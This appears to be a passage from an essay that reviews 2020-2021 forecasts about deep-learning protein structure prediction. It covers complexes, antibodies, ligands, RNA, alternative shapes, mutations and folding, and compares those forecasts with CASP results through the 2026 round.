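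The assessors also looked for local errors in models that were good overall (GDT_TS above 80). They marked stretches of at least three residues where the error averaged 3 Å or more. These errors tended to occur where the protein touched another chain or a neighbour in the crystal, and in parts whose positions were poorly determined by the X-ray data. In such places, the model may reasonably represent the protein on its own. The assessors also saw room for improvement in side chains buried in the protein's core, where that explanation is less convincing.

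Predictors missed no folds at CASP16, in 2024. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* lists shape changes that one chain induces in another among the remaining difficulties. A program that models a chain alone is unlikely to get these changes right, so part of the remaining single-chain problem requires predicting complexes.

AlphaFold3 does well on ordinary chains, with an average TM-score of 0.94 on the 400 recent proteins that Feldman and Skolnick tested. In its call for 2026 targets, CASP tells experimenters that a protein is probably not a suitable challenge if AlphaFold3 can produce a high-quality model of it. The organizers asked instead for membrane proteins, very large proteins, and proteins from viruses and parasites with little evolutionary information. These harder targets should lower the average score, so a drop in 2026 would not mean that the methods had become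 worse.

### Protein complexes

AlQuraishi was optimistic about complexes because he thought most of the intellectual work was already done. His one serious doubt was about the shortage of data. He estimated that about a tenth as many structures were known for complexes as for single proteins. But a chain with several domains also shows how compact units pack against each other, so a network trained on single chains had already learned something about the task. Experimenters were also solving complexes at an accelerating rate. He wrote that the shortage could turn out to be serious, "but I wouldn't bet on it".

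At CASP14, 39 groups modelled 22 complexes, and the most accurate models were still based on known structures of similar complexes. Where no such structure existed, many groups used docking programs, which take a finished model of each component and search for the position in which their surfaces fit together best in shape and electric charge. Some groups also predicted which residues would touch across the interface. This produced some of the best results, but the gains were modest.

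Docking usually starts from the shape each component has on its own, so it has difficulty when the components change shape as they bind. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the components changed shape substantially in at least two of the CASP14 complexes. In three others the chains were intertwined, and two more were coiled coils, in which helices wind around each other. These seven made up about a third of the targets. Overall, the organizers saw little progress since 2018.

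They were nevertheless excited about the next round, for four reasons. More accurate models of the components would make docking more effective, and deep learning had only begun to predict contacts between chains. Baker's group already had a docking method that let the chains change shape, and it had begun to give several chains to a network designed for one, which built the whole complex at once. In March 2022 the organizers again saw clear potential for progress, "especially in the assembly category", according to a notice that [VENETO] boboviz (2022) reposted on a message board hosted by Baker's laboratory.

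They were right. CASP's call for targets describes "an enormous increase in the accuracy of computed protein complexes" at CASP15. CASP (2026) attributes this mainly to deep learning, particularly AlphaFold2 and methods built around it. The last of the four reasons therefore seems to have mattered most, since a design for single chains also worked for complexes once researchers had adapted it. AlQuraishi's comparison between the two problems has held up well, since CASP had tested single-chain prediction for 26 years before AlphaFold2, and the large advance in complexes came only two years after it.

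The advance did not continue at the same pace. For CASP16, CASP counts 209 registered groups and 108 releases of protein complexes over three phases, with no more than 43 in any phase. The same complex could appear in more than one phase. The organizers concluded that the 2024 results "suggest a performance plateau", even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold3 during the round. They still say that current methods predict the structures of many complexes with high accuracy. The methods are weaker on complexes of more than 1,000 residues with a complicated arrangement of subunits, and on those with little evolutionary information about how the chains meet.

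A program can detect a contact between two protein chains much as it does within one chain, from positions that change together across many species. The proteins' relatives preserve this evidence if the two have been partners for hundreds of millions of years, but few relatives share an interface that evolved recently. Even a deep alignment of each protein then reveals little about where the two touch. AlQuraishi had worried about a shortage of structures, but in these cases the shortage is of evidence from sequences.

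A biologist may also not know how many copies of each chain a complex contains (its stoichiometry). A complex with two kinds of chain, and between one and four copies of each, could have any of 16 compositions. At CASP17 the organizers first released every protein target without this information. They then released the complexes again with the correct numbers, and another team, MassiveFold, supplied a large set of AlphaFold-based models of each complex.

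In that second stage a group can do well by recognizing the best of the ready-made models, so its score partly measures how well it selects. CASP has stopped testing whether outside programs can judge models of single proteins, because the accuracy estimates that come with the models are consistently reliable. It kept the test for the interfaces in complexes, where choosing the right model evidently remains harder.

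### Antibodies

Prediction fails most clearly on complexes with antibodies. An antibody is an immune system protein that binds to a particular target, its antigen, such as part of a virus. The body makes new antibodies by shuffling and mutating the genes for their binding regions, often within weeks of an infection. An antibody and its antigen therefore usually have no long shared evolutionary history that would show up in a sequence alignment. A program may predict the shape of each accurately but attach the antibody to the wrong side of the antigen.

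CASP's organizers call immune complexes "a major failure area for current deep learning methods". In 2026 they gave these complexes a separate category and asked for ones containing antibodies, nanobodies (small antibody fragments with a single binding domain) or the receptors that T cells, a type of immune cell, use to recognize their targets. They wanted complexes unlike those already in the archive, because a program can otherwise copy the binding position from a similar structure. Two approaches had looked promising in recent rounds, and the new category should help show whether either works more generally.

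In 2020, AlQuraishi suggested that AlphaFold2 might be more useful for designing antibodies and other protein drugs than for designing small-molecule drugs, because protein drugs depend less on very fine accuracy. The CASP results do not directly contradict him, because CASP tests prediction rather than design. But it helps a designer to know where a proposed antibody will bind, and the programs often get this wrong. AlQuraishi considered how much precision the task requires, but not whether the programs would have any evolutionary evidence to work from.

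### Small molecules

Many drugs are ligands, small organic molecules that fit into a pocket in a protein. AlQuraishi expected ligands to be harder to predict than protein complexes for two reasons. All proteins are chains of the same 20 building blocks, whereas organic molecules vary much more in shape and connections. The data was also worse, because companies kept much of it private and it covered the molecules chemists had happened to study, which are far from a random sample. He concluded that DeepMind could solve "bits and pieces" of the problem but not all of it.

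A more immediate obstacle, in his view, was that AlphaFold2 had learned to predict proteins without their ligands. A pocket can change shape when a molecule enters it, so an accurate model of the empty protein may be inaccurate for the bound one. AlphaFold3 and its open counterparts address this by predicting the protein and ligand together, which researchers call co-folding.

The organizers were hopeful in 2021 but made no firm forecast. Their assessors had found that more accurate protein models would improve existing programs for docking ligands. The organizers wrote that new deep-learning methods had "obvious implications" for drug design if they were as effective as claimed. They expected a separate community test, CACHE, to show whether the methods were.

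Results since then support AlQuraishi's caution. The organizers report that at CASP16, deep-learning predictions of ligand complexes often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially when there was little data on similar complexes. A program can do well on a familiar pocket by placing a new molecule where a similar one sat in its training data. For a new kind of pocket or an unusual molecule, it has to rely on whatever it has learned about how atoms interact. Drug designers often work on such cases, so the average accuracy on familiar proteins would overstate the accuracy they can expect.

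More suitable tests are becoming available. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes the August 2026 release of an open-source co-folding model with 717 new structures of proteins bound to ligands. How well these structures test a program will depend on how much their pockets and molecules differ from those in its training data. Many new ligands in a well-known pocket are a useful test for chemists who work on that protein, but they reveal little about how programs perform on proteins nobody has studied. New public structures also help with the shortage of data that AlQuraishi described.

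A drug must bind strongly, so placing the molecule correctly is only part of the task. A program could put ten ligands in the right places and still rank them in the wrong order of binding strength. In 2026, CASP asked experimenters for affinity rankings, which list ligands by how tightly they bind. Boltz-2, one of the open programs that followed AlphaFold3, already estimates binding strength.

AlQuraishi was less accurate about how DeepMind would publish its work on ligands. He expected it to appear in specialist journals or be kept secret for commercial reasons. AlphaFold3 appeared in *Nature*, although the early restrictions on its code and server support his point about commercial interests.

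### RNA and DNA

RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, and many RNA molecules fold into definite shapes, as proteins do. AlQuraishi thought protein-DNA complexes met enough of DeepMind's usual conditions for the company to attempt them, and AlphaFold3 covers both DNA and RNA. He made no forecast about the structures of RNA molecules themselves.

CASP added RNA in 2022, with 12 targets and 25 research groups. In 2024 the organizers counted 52 releases of RNA targets, including 20 of complexes of several RNA molecules, and another 22 releases of targets that combined protein with RNA or DNA.

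By then some developers were claiming that deep learning had solved the prediction of RNA and DNA structures, a claim CASP's organizers reject. Deep-learning methods were usually no better than older approaches in 2024, or in a later contest on the programming-competition website Kaggle. Both kinds of method "fail badly" when no related structure is known. Protein prediction was in a similar state at the first CASP in 1994, when only a template, meaning a known related structure, reliably helped.

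RNA structure prediction may improve as protein structure prediction did, but this is not certain. New deep-learning methods for RNA are appearing quickly. Experimenters can now obtain certain RNA structures so fast that the organizers planned to shorten the time allowed for some RNA predictions in 2026. Faster experiments would also give programs more RNA structures to learn from. The claims that the problem is solved are premature until programs succeed on RNA with no known relatives.

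### Alternative shapes and disorder

Many proteins have more than one shape. Some have two or three well-defined ones, such as an open and a closed form, and a few switch to a different fold. Others have stretches with no fixed structure, which biologists call disordered. AlQuraishi wrote that predicting a protein's main alternative shapes "possibly" remained a scientific problem after AlphaFold2, and he counted everything else about structure as engineering.

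The organizers found a few encouraging examples at CASP14. The five models submitted for T1053, a bacterial kinase, contained two different arrangements of a segment that was disordered in the crystal. The models of another target, T1024, reproduced some of the flexibility between two domains. The organizers thought that programs should also become able to predict how a ligand changes a protein's shape away from where it binds, if methods for placing the ligand were good enough. They considered a protein's fastest movements beyond the reach of these networks and left them to simulation.

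In the same round, the best models of the NMR target T1027 scored very low. A later analysis by Gaetano Montelione's group found that the protein moves a great deal, so those models may correspond to one of its real shapes. GDT_TS compares a model with only one structure, so a program can lose points for predicting another structure that also exists.

CASP now describes ensembles, or sets of structures for one protein, as a major area of expansion. In 2026 it asked for two types of target, to be assessed by a team led by Montelione. For proteins with a few distinct shapes, each known from experiment, the assessors can score each shape in the usual way. For proteins with a broader range of shapes, they have to calculate what an experiment would measure if the predicted set were correct and compare that with the actual measurements.

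This second comparison can mislead. Suppose that two residues are 30 Å apart in half of a protein's molecules and 60 Å apart in the other half, and that an experiment measures only the average, 45 Å. A prediction with both shapes in equal parts would match the measurement, but so would a single structure with the residues 45 Å apart, even though none of the molecules has that shape. Other kinds of measurement can help rule out the single structure, which is presumably why CASP asked for targets with several kinds of measurement.

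Little evidence so far suggests that current networks have solved this problem. In Mehta's experiments, for example, AlphaFold2 did not recover the second fold of the fold-switching protein KaiB. Low confidence scores help biologists recognize disordered regions, but they don't show which shapes those regions take or how often. In 2021 the organizers said that the field lacked the experimental data to test predictions of this kind, and in 2026 they requested targets in "semi-disordered states" to try to obtain some.

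### Single mutations

Many inherited diseases result from a change to one residue of one protein. AlQuraishi thought that structures for most proteins would help biologists interpret such changes. Before CASP14 he would have said that AlphaFold2 could not predict their effects very well. After seeing the results he was unsure, and called this "a key test of its capabilities".

His earlier doubt was reasonable, because a single mutation changes one letter in an input that may include thousands of related sequences. Tests by Feldman and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold3 has the same weakness to an extreme degree. A program that barely responds to many harmful changes at once is unlikely to respond correctly to one.

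Even a perfect structure predictor would not fully solve the problem of predicting a mutation's effects. Most single mutations leave the fold unchanged, so predicting the same structure is often correct. The mutation may still do harm by making the protein less stable or weakening its binding to a partner, and the folded structure may not show either effect. AlQuraishi's opinion before CASP14 has therefore held up better than the more open one he formed in the week of the results.

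### How proteins fold

AlQuraishi was most cautious about predicting the process of folding. He thought this much harder than predicting the final structure, because a program has to describe a series of changing shapes. There was almost no experimental data to test such a program against and no agreed measure of success. He guessed that DeepMind might need ten times the resources it had already used, and that its managers would see little point in funding the work after already announcing a victory over "protein folding".

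The five years he allowed ended in December 2025 without a comparable advance. Reviews from 2025 and 2026 still treat how proteins fold as an open question, and Mehta's encouraging result for ubiquitin covers only one protein. DeepMind's next major program, AlphaFold3, dealt with complexes and ligands rather than the folding process, as AlQuraishi's reasoning about the company would suggest.

AlQuraishi's forecast was cautious. It gave no date by which anyone would succeed, and it could fail only if DeepMind succeeded early. It still deserves some credit, since he made it within days of the greatest surprise of his career, when it would have been easy to expect DeepMind to solve everything. CASP's new category covers the shapes a protein takes but not how it reaches them, so researchers who work on folding still have no contest like the one that attracted DeepMind to structure prediction.

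### CASP17 in 2026

The CASP17 organizers released the first targets in late April 2026 and declared the prediction season over on 11 September. The conference was due to open on 30 November, and the numerical results were due online a day earlier.

*我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, by 毛 and 杨 (2026), is a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua from the day the conference opened in Rome. They write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in single chains, stoichiometry prediction, protein complexes overall and immune complexes. The team also came first among automatic servers for complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA.

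The report gives rankings but no accuracy scores, and its information comes from the supercomputer centre, which supplied part of the winning team. First place in immune complexes shows that the team did better than its competitors, but it could have come first whether it made a breakthrough or every group got most antibodies wrong.

The team's program, EnsembleFold, gathers additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among the resulting models. The leading groups of 2022 worked in much the same way. If this approach was still winning in 2026, probably no single new program has outperformed the others as clearly as AlphaFold2 did in 2020.

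CASP itself had needed financial help. In July 2025, [VENETO] boboviz (2025) relayed a report by the health news site STAT that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to CASP. John Moult told STAT the money would last about 12 months, and nobody disclosed the amount. The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which had long paid for CASP's prediction centre, still appears on the website as a sponsor. DeepMind has helped pay for a test of programs that compete with its own, although independent assessors still judge the models.

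Targets are also hard to find. Experimenters supplied about 1,300 over the first sixteen rounds, but the organizers now want only the kinds of structure that current programs struggle to predict, and say this makes good sets harder to obtain. When a category has few targets, one or two unusual ones can change the result, so even a large gain in predicting antibodies or RNA may need a second round to confirm it.

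### Where experts were too optimistic

The forecasts of 2020 and 2021 were much better than those of 2018, partly because AlQuraishi now asked which problems had plenty of data and a clear measure of success. By that standard, complexes ranked first, ligands second and folding last, and programs have made progress in the same order.

The remaining forecasting errors were mostly too optimistic, whereas those before CASP14 had been too pessimistic. Those who declared RNA solved were the furthest off. AlQuraishi was hopeful about antibodies but overlooked how little can be learned from evolution about how they bind. The organizers expected that programs would soon handle a protein's response to a ligand, but this has not yet been convincingly tested. AlQuraishi's larger claim, that nearly everything except folding had become engineering, is harder to judge. It fits the rapid gain in complexes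 in 2022. The plateau in 2024 is some evidence against it, but that is only one round, and engineering problems can also take a long time.

| Problem | Forecast in 2020 or 2021 | State in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein complexes | Easier than single chains had been; the next barrier to fall | Very large gain in 2022, plateau in 2024; often accurate, but weak on large complexes and recent interfaces | Right about the direction |
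| Antibody binding | AlphaFold2 may be more useful for protein drugs than for small molecules | A major failure area at CASP | Too optimistic so far |
| Small-molecule ligands | DeepMind will solve parts of the problem, not all of it | Often less accurate than experiment, especially for unfamiliar complexes | Right |
| RNA structure | None by AlQuraishi; developers later claimed a solution | Usually no better than older methods; poor without a related structure | Later claims too optimistic |
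| Alternative shapes | Possibly still a scientific problem; changes caused by ligands should become predictable | No general method; CASP is still developing the tests | Doubt justified, hope unconfirmed |
| Disordered regions | Too little data to judge | Programs can flag them but not reliably describe their shapes | No forecast to score |
| Single mutations | Doubtful before CASP14, uncertain after it | AlphaFold3 barely responds even to many harmful changes | The earlier doubt was right |
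| Folding process | No comparable advance by DeepMind in under five years | No such advance by December 2025 | Right |
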